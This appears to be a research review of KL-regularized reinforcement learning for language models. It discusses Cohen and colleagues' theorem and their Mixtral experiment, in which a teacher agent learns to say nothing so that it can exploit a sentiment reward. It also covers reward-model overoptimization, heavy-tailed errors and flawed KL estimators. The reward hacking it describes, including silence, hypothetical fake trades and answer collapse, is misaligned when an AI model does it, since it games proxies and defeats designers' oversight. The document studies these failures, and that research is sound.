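An obvious response is to set the budget below B. If B is 60 bits, a budget of 10 nats can't cover a certain switch to the near-optimal policy. But the agent can randomize when E happens, following the near-optimal policy with some probability p and imitating otherwise. The calculation is the same as for a single choice in the trading example, with 2^−60 in place of 1%:

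| KL budget (nats) | Probability of switching that the budget allows |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 1 in a billion billion |
| 0.1 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 10 | 25% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 41.6 | 100% |

A smaller budget reduces the risk roughly in proportion. Whether that is enough depends on how bad the outcome would be. A budget of one nat still lets the near-optimal policy run in about one episode in 37, up from practically never, and a designer worried about an irreversible catastrophe would hardly accept that.

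A very small budget also rules out most of the improvement expected from reinforcement learning. Suppose designers want the agent to do slightly better than the traders at every step and allow 0.01 nats per action, enough to raise the probability of a choice from 50% to about 57%. Over 10,000 actions, this adds up to 100 nats, more than twice what a permanent switch requires. A total budget that permits small improvements at every step therefore also permits one very large change.

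A penalty has the same problem as a budget. If switching raises expected reward by 0.01 per action compared with imitation, it gains 100 over 10,000 actions and incurs a penalty of 41.6β, so switching is better than imitating whenever β is below about 2.4. Doubling the episode length doubles the gain but doesn't change the penalty.

### Constants that nobody knows

All these figures depend on the assumed 60 bits, which the theory gives no way to check. No program can compute K in general, and its value depends on the programming language. By a standard result, the invariance theorem, changing the language alters every description length by at most a constant that is the same for all objects, but that constant can be enormous. The philosopher Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, stresses that for any given sequence, the difference between two languages "can be literally anything".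 One could even design a language in which every program with an "after E, optimize" clause is absurdly long, and the theorem would still hold for it, but d would be too large for the theorem to matter.

K(U) is perhaps the most important unknown. If the agent observes its reward through a channel, U can be as simple as "add up the numbers in that channel". If U is a neural network with billions of parameters, describing it from scratch might take billions of bits, and no realistic budget would come near the bound.

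Ebtekar and colleagues measure description length relative to an "information vantage point", meaning all the background information that a predictor can look up. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but for someone who knows where to find a copy, the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough. Likewise, if the file that contains the reward network is part of the imitator's background information, a short pointer to the file replaces the billions of bits. The choice of language also becomes less of a problem, since the background can include every language already in use. But this is a concern for the safety argument, because the more an imitator can look up, the shorter the descriptions become and the lower the bound may fall.

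### An imitator that nobody can build

Solomonoff induction learns every computable sequence, but it is not computable, and no computable predictor can do the same. Sterkenburg presents a short form of the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument for this. Given any computable predictor of zeros and ones, a program can generate a sequence by always choosing a next digit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The sequence is therefore computable, but the predictor never learns it.

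Computers can approximate the ideal imitator more closely with more computation, but the estimates may get worse before they get better, and no general method shows how close they are. Cohen and colleagues define their regularized agent using such an approximation and draw their conclusion for the limit of unlimited computation. With finite computation, the approximation may not have run the "after E, optimize" programs long enough to include their predictions. Those programs would be among the slowest on the list because they contain a planner that searches possible futures by brute force. A real imitator might restrain the optimizer much better than the theorem suggests because it lacks the computing power to represent such hypotheses.

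Cohen and colleagues say the main limitation of their negative results is that the algorithm is unrealistic. But they describe Solomonoff induction as a formal version of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning about probabilities. They argue that if something goes wrong even with this kind of reasoning, people should be wary of the same problem as machine learning systems become more careful and open-minded.

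The reply assumes that progress in machine learning leads toward this ideal, which is disputed. Ebtekar and colleagues cite what they call preliminary evidence for this assumption. It includes a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that in wide neural networks, a disproportionate share of parameter settings computes functions that much narrower networks could also compute. This is a bias toward simplicity, though not quite toward short programs. They also cite work by Grau-Moya and colleagues, who trained a network on data from random programs to approximate Solomonoff induction.

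Sterkenburg thinks that calling a language model an approximation of Solomonoff induction reveals little about how it will behave, because any computable predictor counts as one under some choice of programming language and limit on computation. He would rather study the particular biases of each real learner.

His criticism weakens the reply more than it weakens the proof. The proof requires only that the imitator give a weight that isn't vanishingly small to "as before until E, then a simple policy with high reward". It doesn't require an imitator that can learn every computable sequence. The KL for the switch is bounded for any Bayesian imitator with that property, however little it otherwise resembles Solomonoff induction. Only experiments can settle whether a trained language model behaves as if it had the property.

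## A language model that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model that was close to the state of the art at the time. They used the base version, which is trained only to predict text. Mixtral is not an explicit Bayesian mixture, but its training minimizes KL(source of the text||model), the same direction of KL divergence that the guarantee for Bayesian prediction bounds.

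### The task

The agent plays a teacher in a written conversation with a student. Mixtral writes the student's lines and is also the agent's base policy. After each student reply, DistilBERT, a small language model that classifies sentiment, scores the reply from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). The agent receives that score as its reward. The episode ends when the transcript reaches 256 tokens.

A student's cheerfulness is plausibly a sign of good teaching, as long as the teacher talks like a person. But few people would want that cheerfulness maximized, so it is the kind of proxy reward that KL regularization is supposed to make safe.

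The reward is also easy to exploit. The agent collects a score after every reply and the episode has a fixed number of tokens, so many short exchanges can earn more than a few long ones. An empty reply counts as neutral and earns 0.5. Suppose an ordinary exchange takes 40 tokens and a silent one, which contains only the speakers' labels, takes 8. In 240 tokens, six ordinary exchanges earn a total of 6 if the student is delighted every time, while 30 silent ones earn 15.

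### A budget built into the policy

Cohen and colleagues trained the agent with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. Developers who train language models this way usually apply a fixed penalty per nat of KL divergence at every token. Cohen and colleagues tried this but could not find a penalty that worked. Once the agent found a strategy with high enough reward, the penalty became too small to matter. When they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the agent never started to learn.

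So they designed a network that limits the total KL directly. For each token the teacher writes, it works as follows:

1. The network computes an adjustment to Mixtral's score for each of the 32,000 possible tokens. The adjusted scores define a new distribution, a, alongside Mixtral's own distribution, b.
2. One extra output sets the fraction of the remaining KL budget to use on this token. Before training, the fraction is 1/16.
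3. The program looks for a mixture αa + (1 − α)b, with α between 0 and 1, whose KL divergence from b equals that amount. If even a is too close to b, it uses a.
4. The program draws a token from the mixture and subtracts ln(mixture(token)/b(token)) from the remaining budget.

The amount subtracted in step 4 averages to the KL at that token, so the running total tracks the KL for the episode. If the program draws a token that the agent has made less likely than under Mixtral, the remaining budget grows. The agent can also save its budget for later, as the theorem assumes.

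Each agent trained for 6 million steps, and the budget rose from zero to its final value over the first 3 million. Cohen and colleagues trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10. They discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

### Silence and single spacing

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent, playing the teacher, learned to say nothing. It used much of the budget in the first few turns to establish a pattern of empty replies. The student then said nothing either, and the agent received a reward of 0.5 for each silent exchange. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more exchanges. Like the pattern of empty replies, this switch used the budget essentially only once.

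A budget of 10 nats was too small for the agent to make the change in spacing or guarantee empty replies. The agent still used almost all of it to steer the conversation toward silence, with what Cohen and colleagues call "moderate success".

Continued silence added little to the KL divergence because, after several empty replies, Mixtral predicts another one. The imitator in the trading example similarly updates on the agent's actions.

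Cohen and colleagues generated the student's replies at a temperature of 0.05, which probably made the pattern more stable. A lower temperature makes a model favor its most likely tokens more strongly, and at 0.05 a token that was twice as likely as another becomes about a million times as likely. Once silence is the simulated student's most likely response, the student almost never breaks it, whereas a real student might ask what was wrong.

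To compare the agents, Cohen and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI chat model, judge pairs of transcripts. It chose the "better" teacher in each pair and the one whose behavior was "more complex/unpredictable". The table gives the share of comparisons that the more optimized teacher won, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against base model | 11.3% ± 3.6 | 4.0% ± 2.2 |
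| 10 nats against base model | 15.3% ± 4.1 | 29.0% ± 5.1 |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% ± 4.3 | 14.3% ± 4.0 |

So more optimization made the teacher worse and simpler. Intervals of this width correspond to about 300 judgments per comparison, so chance in the choice of transcripts can't explain the result. But each budget had only three usable training runs, and the intervals give little information about how much a fourth would differ.

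### Longer conversations on the same budget

Cohen and colleagues then doubled the episode length to 512 tokens, kept the total budgets the same, and trained the agents for another 3 million steps. The longer episodes halved the average KL per token. If this average were a good measure of the restraint, we would expect the teacher to behave more normally, or at least odd replies to make up a smaller share of the conversation.

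With a budget of 10 nats, empty replies were about as frequent as before, and with 20 nats they became more frequent. Once the agent has established a pattern of empty replies, extra length only adds more of them. A budget of 10 nats over 256 tokens and a budget of 20 nats over 512 tokens both average 0.039 nats per token, but only the larger total made the agent reliably silent.

The average KL divergence can be low even without a KL penalty. One of the two trained models in *Sparse but Critical* was trained without KL regularization, yet its predictions barely changed at most positions. Training mostly shifted probability among tokens that were already likely under the original model.

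The difference between total and per-token KL also affects how training algorithms apply the penalty. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) describes a popular implementation that computes a separate KL loss for each token and adds up the gradients, which are the directions in which to change the network. The sum is not the gradient of the total KL. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that the gradient of the total weights each token by the log ratios of that token and all later ones, while the per-token version uses only the token's own log ratio.

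For the silent teacher, the first empty reply has a high KL but lowers the KL of later empty replies. The per-token version omits that reduction, so training with it might take longer to find a one-time switch. This version also omits any later divergence that an ordinary-looking token leads to, so relying on it as a safeguard would be a mistake.

### One in 22,026

The experiment measures how far the agent moved from Mixtral, but Cohen and colleagues rely on a rough estimate of how far it moved from real teachers.

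If an agent is always silent and its KL from Mixtral is at most 10 nats, Mixtral must give silence a probability of at least e^−10, or 1 in 22,026. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that in even one in 22,000 real conversations, a teacher would repeatedly say nothing to a student who has just said "I didn't want to bother you." They infer that the agent's KL from the source of the data is more than 10 nats, even though its KL from Mixtral is not. Their explanation is that an imitator easily behaves unlike the demonstrators as long as the behavior is simple.

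The figure of 22,026 assumes that the agent is always silent, and the agent with 10 nats was not. Suppose it establishes lasting silence in only a share p of episodes. Sorting episodes into "silent" and "not silent" can't increase the KL divergence, so the two-outcome formula from the trading example gives the lowest probability that Mixtral could assign to silence:

| Share of episodes with lasting silence | Lowest possible probability under Mixtral |
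|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 22,026 |
| 90% | 1 in 96,000 |
| 80% | 1 in 500,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 1.9 billion |

If the agent fell silent in half of its episodes, silence alone would prove a KL of more than 10 nats from human teachers only if they fell silent in fewer than one conversation in 1.9 billion. If the agent were reliably silent, proving a KL of more than 20 nats would require a human rate below 1 in 485 million. Human teachers may well fall silent that rarely, but it is much harder to be sure of this than of a rate below 1 in 22,000, the threshold for reliable silence and 10 nats.

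The probability Mixtral gives to silence also depends on whose behavior it imitates. A model trained on large amounts of internet text has probably seen blank forms and broken transcripts, so it might give silence a probability that is accurate for its training data but far higher than the chance that a real teacher would stay silent. This would be no safer, because the KL penalty for silence would still be small, but the cause would be the training data rather than the model's uncertainty about people.

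### How cheap is an empty reply?

Other researchers have measured the probability of an empty reply directly. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, searched exhaustively for the output that a translation model considered likeliest. For more than half of the sentences, it was an empty translation. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, extended the search to LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, and two versions of it that other developers had trained to follow instructions. They used 1,000 prompts:

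| Model | Average probability of an empty reply | KL to make it certain | Prompts where it is the likeliest reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 1 in 9,100 | 9.1 nats | 70.7% |
| Alpaca | 1 in 56,000 | 10.9 nats | 16% |
| Guanaco | 1 in 400,000 | 12.9 nats | 7.7% |

The averages are geometric means, so their logarithms give the average KL needed to make the reply certain. The last column matters because a policy that always gives the same reply has the lowest KL when that reply is the most likely one. For most prompts to LLaMA-7B, the fixed reply with the lowest KL is an empty one. Guanaco's training examples always contained full answers, which made empty replies 44 times rarer than in LLaMA-7B, but the KL needed to force them rose by only 3.8 nats.

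Yoshida and colleagues warn against treating these most likely outputs as proof of a faulty model. Suppose a scientific paper has 2^100 equally good abstracts. Even if only one in a trillion training examples contains one of ten bad outputs instead, each bad output is more likely than any single good abstract, and a perfect model would reproduce this ranking.

A better test compares the probability the model gives to an empty output with how often empty outputs occur in the data. Yoshida and colleagues come close to this. They trained a version of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, to write the last sentence of short stories. The training stories were clean, but the model still gave an empty ending a probability of about 4 or 5 in 10,000. They call this a definite model error and think it is probably left over from earlier training.

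### Overrated nonsense

In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) trained one language model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as an artificial language whose true probabilities they knew. They then trained other models on samples of that language and compared each model's probabilities with the true ones.

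The new models gave too little probability to sentences from the language, especially rare ones. To find where the missing probability went, LeBrun and colleagues made up to 30 edits to each sentence by swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing words. The models gave too much probability to these damaged sentences. Training on 30 million sentences instead of 1 million reduced the underestimation, but the improvement leveled off before the error disappeared.

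The imitators assign too much probability to things their source almost never produces, and the argument against KL regularization depends on errors in this direction. But the models are small by current standards, and randomly damaged sentences are not simple, so the experiment did not test for the preference for simple behavior on which the theorem depends.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, come closer to testing it. They studied a model with only 8 million parameters that writes children's stories, and looked for stories that are very hard to read by a standard formula based on word and sentence length. They sampled from the tilted distribution that is optimal under a KL penalty when the reward is reading difficulty. Their samples therefore approximate what an ideal KL-regularized optimizer would do with this model, although they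 used no reinforcement learning.

Many of the most difficult stories were extremely repetitive. In one, a character's name turned into the syllable "ru" repeated more than 50 times. The model still gave such text a high probability, though Dorman and colleagues point out that no person would write it. They suggest that the model falls back on basic patterns that favor repetition when it is outside the range of its training data.

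A different model with a different reward produced a result much like the silent teacher. In both cases, optimizing for reward while staying close to a language model led to a simple pattern that the policy could continue with little additional KL penalty. But a model this small may be unusually prone to repetition, so the result is weak evidence about the largest current models.

### Probabilities too small to see in testing

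With a KL budget of 20 nats, a policy can be certain to produce an event that the base policy would produce once in 485 million episodes. Developers who test the base policy by sampling from it would almost certainly never see that event. Several groups published better methods in 2026.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train an altered copy of the model to produce the rare event more often. To correct for the alteration, they weight each sample by how much more likely it was under the original model than under the copy. They tested the method on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion, using GPT-2 Small and a Google Gemma-2 model with 2.6 billion parameters. For events on GPT-2 below one in 10 million, 95% of estimates from 128 samples were within about 1.2 orders of magnitude of the true probability, on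 average across events. An error of that size changes the probability by a factor of 16 but the KL by only 2.8 nats, so even a rough estimate could help set a KL budget.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) estimate rare events without training a second model. They repeatedly shift their sampling toward partial outputs that seem more likely to lead to the event, guided by the model's internal activations, and report better estimates on safety-related tasks for both small and large models. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps and multiplies their conditional probabilities.

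With tools like these, developers could estimate the KL needed to make a particular bad behavior likely and set the budget well below it. But they would have to specify the behavior in advance, while the optimizer can exploit any behavior that earns a high reward. The estimates also cover only the model, so checking the inference from 22,026 would require counting how often real teachers fall silent.

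### What remains untested

Cohen and colleagues say that the experiment doesn't test one premise of their argument, which is that nearly optimal policies are simple. Silence is probably optimal for this reward, but that isn't why it is simple, since an empty reply would have a short description whatever the reward was. If the reward required a complicated strategy, such as winning a negotiation, a high score might require far more than 20 nats.

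The experiment also used only one base model and one reward function, which rewarded short exchanges. Discarding the weakest of the four agents with 10 nats is reasonable for a claim about capable optimizers, but that agent did not find a comparably rewarding strategy. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that both Mixtral and their training process were too weak to validate the theory directly. The experiment does show that a real optimizer, starting from a real language model, can find a simple behavior and keep it up for a whole episode with little additional KL.

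### Penalizing summaries as well as tokens

In an online discussion of the paper, one reader compared the result to adversarial examples, images that an attacker has changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. The agent maximizes a faulty reward while staying close to the base model, much as the attacker maximizes the classifier's error while staying close to the original image.

Some defenses against adversarial images examine the image at several scales, and the reader wondered whether the same idea would work for text. The KL penalty would apply to a high-level summary of the conversation as well as to its tokens. "The teacher ignores the student" is a strange summary, even if each empty reply looks unremarkable after the previous one. The reader added that strange summaries might not be improbable, and that someone would have to test this.

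Applying the same KL limit to summaries of the transcripts would not constrain the agent any further, because summarizing groups transcripts together, and grouping can't increase KL divergence. If the agent's transcripts are within 10 nats of Mixtral's, then summaries of the agent's transcripts are also within 10 nats of summaries of Mixtral's.

A tighter limit on summaries could help. If Mixtral gives lasting silence a probability of 1 in 22,026, a limit of 1 nat on the summaries would hold silence to about 14% of episodes, while the agent could still use the rest of its 10 nats on wording. Designers could also compare the agent's summaries with those of real conversations, which would avoid Mixtral's overestimate of silence. But they would need enough real conversations to tell a rare summary from one that never occurs, and they would have none for an unfamiliar situation.

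## The KL penalty in language-model training since 2022

Cohen and colleagues also apply the argument to ordinary training, beyond the silent-teacher experiment designed to test it. They say it helps explain a failure that OpenAI researchers measured in 2022 in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method used to train ChatGPT. In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and a language model is then trained to earn high scores from the reward model. The score only approximates people's judgment, so a bad response can still score well.

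### A true reward that rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a language model is optimized too far against a proxy reward model. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, then optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked its scores from both the proxy and the gold model. The language model had already been trained to imitate human demonstrations, so the KL divergence from its initial policy measured how far it had moved from an imitation of people.

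The gold score rose at first, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Write d for the square root of the KL from the starting model, and a and b for constants fitted to the data. The gold score is then close to

- d × (a − b × d) for best-of-n sampling
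- d × (a − b × ln d) for reinforcement learning.

According to these formulas, the gold score rises to a peak and then falls back to its starting level as KL increases. It reaches that level at four times the peak's KL for best-of-n sampling, and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. These KL values can be small, since choosing the best of 60,000 responses produces a KL of only about 10 nats.

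Larger proxy models and more comparisons improved the gold scores. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) builds on this and treats the amount of preference data and the KL budget as separate quantities. Increasing the language model's size from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters barely changed the KL at which the gold score peaked and began to decline.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on the comparisons without a separate reward model. In those experiments, smaller models and models with smaller KL budgets relied more on simple features such as response length.

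An optimizer can find policies with a high proxy reward and a low real reward at only moderate KL. One explanation, from Cohen and colleagues, is that an imitator gives simple, inhuman behavior too much probability and the optimizer amplifies that behavior. Gao and colleagues mainly blame the reward model, which learned from ordinary responses and becomes unreliable as the language model moves away from them. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

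Both explanations could be right, because the failure requires a reward model that overrates a behavior and a base policy that makes the behavior likely enough to keep the KL penalty small. But the 2022 data support the second explanation much more directly. Gao and colleagues did not compare the starting model's probabilities with people's, and even a perfect imitation of people would occasionally write a long, rambling answer that an optimizer could amplify. The finding about length fits Cohen and colleagues' emphasis on simplicity, but it doesn't show that the imitation was at fault.

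Most of Gao and colleagues' training runs had no KL penalty. Adding one raised the proxy score at a given KL but not the gold score. The penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

### Heavy-tailed errors and a perfect base policy

A KL penalty can also fail when the base policy is a perfect copy of the trusted policy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the proxy reward as the sum of the true utility and an error. The failure can occur when the error makes the proxy reward heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a reward above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as t grows. Their construction is short:

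1. Choose a gain c and a large threshold t.
2. Raise the total probability of outcomes with a reward above t to c/t, and shrink the probability of everything else in proportion.
3. The outcomes above t now add at least (c/t) × t = c to the average reward.
4. For large t, the KL from the base policy is at most (c/t) × ln(1/P), where P is the base policy's probability of a reward above t. With a heavy tail, ln(1/P) grows more slowly than t, so the KL goes to zero.

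Suppose the careful traders themselves are the base policy, but the firm's accounting software sometimes records absurd profits. Let the probability that a recorded profit exceeds t be 1/t³ for any t above 1, which makes the average 1.5. With c = 10, the construction gives:

| Threshold t | Base probability of exceeding t | New probability | New average reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 16.5 | 0.15 |
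| 1 million | 1 in a billion billion | 1 in 100,000 | 16.5 | 0.0003 |

A larger c would give a larger gain, and a high enough threshold would again make the KL negligible.

Kwa and colleagues show that if true utility is not heavy-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the base policy has almost the same true utility. The main loss is then usefulness, because the agent reports enormous profits but trades no better than the traders the base policy imitates. It also can't do anything those traders would never do. But if real losses are heavy-tailed, the same construction applies to them, and a policy very close to the traders' could have a much worse average outcome.

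Limiting the reward to a fixed range prevents this failure, but Cohen and colleagues' theorem still applies because it already assumes utilities between 0 and 1. Limits also have a drawback when large values are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and a clipped reward gives the agent no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

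Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores that a 7-billion-parameter reward model gave to 16,000 texts from a chat model were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Producing the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would take 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.026.

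If a reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of the true utility, and that utility has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty eventually makes the true utility arbitrarily high. Gao and colleagues saw true utility fall instead. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the errors aren't independent, so the responses a reward model overrates most tend to be bad. Another possibility is that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open reward models.

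### Where developers keep the penalty and where they drop it

The first RLHF work on language models, in 2019, aimed for a particular KL divergence. Lambert explains in *Lecture 10* of a 2026 course on training language models that a controller raised the penalty β when the KL was above the target and lowered it when the KL was below, by at most 2% at a time. This is close to a KL budget. Developers later switched to a small fixed β or dropped the penalty.

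RLHF with a learned reward model generally keeps the KL penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the penalty as typical and says the reference is often the supervised fine-tuned model, a language model trained further on example responses. The reference is what Cohen and colleagues call the base policy.

Training for reasoning often replaces the reward model with a check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Lambert writes that developers of reasoning models often dropped the KL penalty to help the models learn, and that such checks are much less prone to overoptimization than reward models. Some training methods still include the penalty. *iGRPO* (2026) penalizes each token's divergence from a reference policy and raises a 14-billion-parameter model's score on a 2025 mathematics competition from 61% to 66%.

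The penalty is disappearing from training recipes for agents that use tools over many steps. Lambert reports that the developers of GLM-5, an open-weight Chinese model, removed it "to accelerate RL improvement". He also reports that the recipes for Moonshot AI's Kimi models, from K2 to K3, have neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. He and his colleagues tested a small penalty in TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. The penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe sets its coefficient, β, to zero.

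Developers of these agents worry more about a mismatch within the training system. One copy of the model generates long sequences of actions while another learns from them, and the learner has changed by the time the data arrive. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a rule that excludes any token whose probability has changed too much since the model generated it. The rule keeps training stable, but it compares the model with a recent version of itself, so it does not limit the total distance from human behavior.

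A kind of KL penalty returns in GLM-5's last training stage. For each token in the model's generated responses, the logarithm of the ratio of a teacher's probability to the model's own replaces the usual reward signal. On average, this quantity is the negative of the model's KL divergence from the teacher. But the teachers are final checkpoints from earlier stages, which include reinforcement learning, so the penalty pulls the model toward policies that rewards have already changed.

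### A statement that no longer holds

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024, and repeated in the 2025 conference version of their paper, that all current cutting-edge language models are reinforcement learning agents with a KL penalty toward a purely predictive base policy. The claim no longer holds. GLM-5's agent training and the recent Kimi recipes have no such penalty, and where developers keep one, the reference may be a model already trained on rewards. A model fine-tuned only on examples is still an imitator, though the examples may come from another model instead of people. Open recipes don't cover closed models, so outsiders don't know how common the penalty is among the strongest models.

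Dropping the KL penalty doesn't resolve the safety concern. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that when β = 0, the objective depends only on the expected reward, not on the base model. The theorem is then irrelevant because there is no KL penalty to rely on, and safety depends on the quality of the reward and the limits of the optimizer.

Lambert points to research by Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning tends to settle on solutions close to the original model in KL, even without a penalty. This closeness helps a model keep its old skills, but it is weaker evidence of safety. In the trading example, a policy only 4.6 nats from the imitator places fake orders every time.

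Where a KL penalty is still used, it can be weak. Open-instruct, an open-source training library, uses a fixed β of 0.05. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the optimal policy under this penalty multiplies the reference policy's odds of a correct answer over a wrong one by e^20, or about 485 million. The actual figure depends on how the code scales rewards and averages over tokens, and training usually stops well before the optimum. Still, a penalty this small would do little to prevent a behavior that the reference policy produces once in a million responses, if that behavior earned full reward.

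### When the reference moves

Some recipes keep a KL penalty but update the reference during training. *ARMOR* (2026) sets the reference to the best model found so far, so that the penalty discourages departures from a policy known to work. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) uses the copy of the model that generated the data, which removes the need for a separate reference model.

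Replacing the reference policy with the newly trained policy after each round lets training move further from the original base policy. If training reaches the optimum in each round, the first round multiplies each base probability by exp(R/β), apart from the normalizing constant, and the second round does so again. After k rounds, the policy is the same as after one round with a penalty coefficient of β/k.

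In the earlier fire-sale example with β = 1, the best policy under a fixed reference holds a fire sale 0.27% of the time, however long training continues. If designers reset the reference to the current policy after each round, the probability reaches 13% after five rounds and 96% after ten. The policy ends up far from the traders' behavior even though the penalty is the same in each round.

Resetting the reference policy can still improve results. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares resets with a fixed KL coefficient β and with a schedule that lowers the coefficient to β/k in round k. The schedule has the same optimal policy as resets in each round. It beat the fixed penalty, but resets beat both. The suggested reason is that a reset keeps the policy near a region that the reward model scored highly in an earlier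 round.

Stability is another reason to keep a penalty with a moving reference. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trains models from scratch with a penalty of β = 0.04 toward the policy that generated the current data. Without the penalty, the popular algorithm GRPO collapsed when rewards came only at the end of a task, and errors increased during training. This benefit is unrelated to staying close to human behavior, because the experiments had no policy that imitated humans.

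### Penalties that don't penalize what they measure

Computing the exact KL over all possible responses is impossible in practice, so training code estimates it from samples. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested two common estimators. Write r for the reference's probability of a token divided by the trained model's. The estimator K1 is −ln r, and K3 is r − 1 − ln r. Both give the right KL on average, but training depends on their gradients, and these depend on whether the code subtracts the estimate from the reward or adds it to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes:

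| Estimator | Where the code puts it | Gradient correct on average? | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Yes | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | No | Unstable |
| K3 | Reward | No | Collapsed |
| K3 | Loss | No | Stable |

Shah and colleagues found that the correct version produced better models, both on the mathematics used for training and on science questions outside it. With K1 in the loss, the average gradient of the penalty is zero, so a developer can set a large β and monitor a correct estimate of the KL while the penalty does nothing to restrain the policy.

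K3 in the loss, the version that GRPO popularized, has a less obvious flaw. Shah and colleagues show that its gradient weights each token by r, the ratio of the token's probability under the reference to its probability under the trained model. Averaging over tokens from the trained model therefore gives an average over tokens from the reference, which is the gradient of KL(reference||proposed) for a single choice. This order is wrong for safety because the divergence hardly changes as an action becomes rarer under the reference, so the penalty only weakly discourages behavior that the reference almost never produces. It also omits each token's effects on later tokens.

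*ARMOR* points out that, even with its arguments in the right order, KL(proposed||reference) doesn't penalize a policy for abandoning most of what the reference does. The policy can collapse onto a narrow "shortcut" with little penalty if the reference already contains that shortcut, and the ideal Bayesian imitator contains almost every simple shortcut.

A KL penalty may not stop a model from exploiting rewards that it generates for itself. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) considers models that earn a reward when their final answer agrees with the majority of their own attempts. A model can earn this reward by always giving the same answer, right or wrong. Changing only the final answer incurs the KL penalty on a few tokens, while changing the reasoning incurs it on many, so the penalty favors a collapse of the answer alone. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) reports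 tests that reward a model for its own confidence. A KL penalty with β = 0.005 slowed the loss of diversity in models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, but in several tests it only delayed the collapse.

A bad reward and a weak penalty caused the failures in these cases, which don't test whether the imitator misjudged people. They do resemble the silent teacher case in that a small, well-placed change in probabilities is enough to earn the reward.

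### Putting the pessimism in the reward model

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic base policy. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, make the reward model pessimistic instead. Their method, PET, starts from an ordinary reward model and a base policy that imitates the responses in the training data. It then adjusts the reward model to minimize

(average score of best-of-n responses − average score of reference responses) + weight × prediction error on the human comparisons.

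PET lowers the reward model's scores for whatever responses an optimizer would choose, while keeping the model consistent with the human judgments. Many reward models fit a limited set of comparisons about equally well, and PET favors those that give the optimizer's choices little advantage. The highest-ranked responses change as the reward model changes, so PET repeats the process on the new ones.

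Xu and colleagues tested PET on summarizing online posts. Summaries chosen by best-of-n sampling beat human-written ones 32.0% of the time with the ordinary reward model and 39.2% of the time with PET. They also used reinforcement learning to train a policy on PET's pessimistic reward with no KL penalty. The policy had a large KL divergence from the original data, but it generally performed as well as or better than leading alternatives. The KL penalty was therefore unnecessary in these tests, and a large KL divergence was not by itself a sign of a bad policy. However, the tests covered short texts of a familiar kind, and the best-of-n summaries still lost to human ones more often than they won.

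A wrong base policy can make the KL penalty for a harmful action small. PET avoids this part of the problem because it has no KL penalty. But Xu and colleagues prove their guarantee only for policies that the dataset covers, and the dataset doesn't cover unprecedented situations. If no human comparison involves trading after a halt, the data don't show how to score fake orders placed then.

PET might still lower the score of fake orders, but only if its search samples them. If the base policy gives fake orders a probability of 1%, they appear in about 63% of batches of 100 candidates. At one in a million, they appear in about one batch in 10,000, so PET would hardly ever correct their score. Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty could later find them. A base policy that overestimates the probability of fake orders would help, because they would appear in more batches and PET could correct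 their score.

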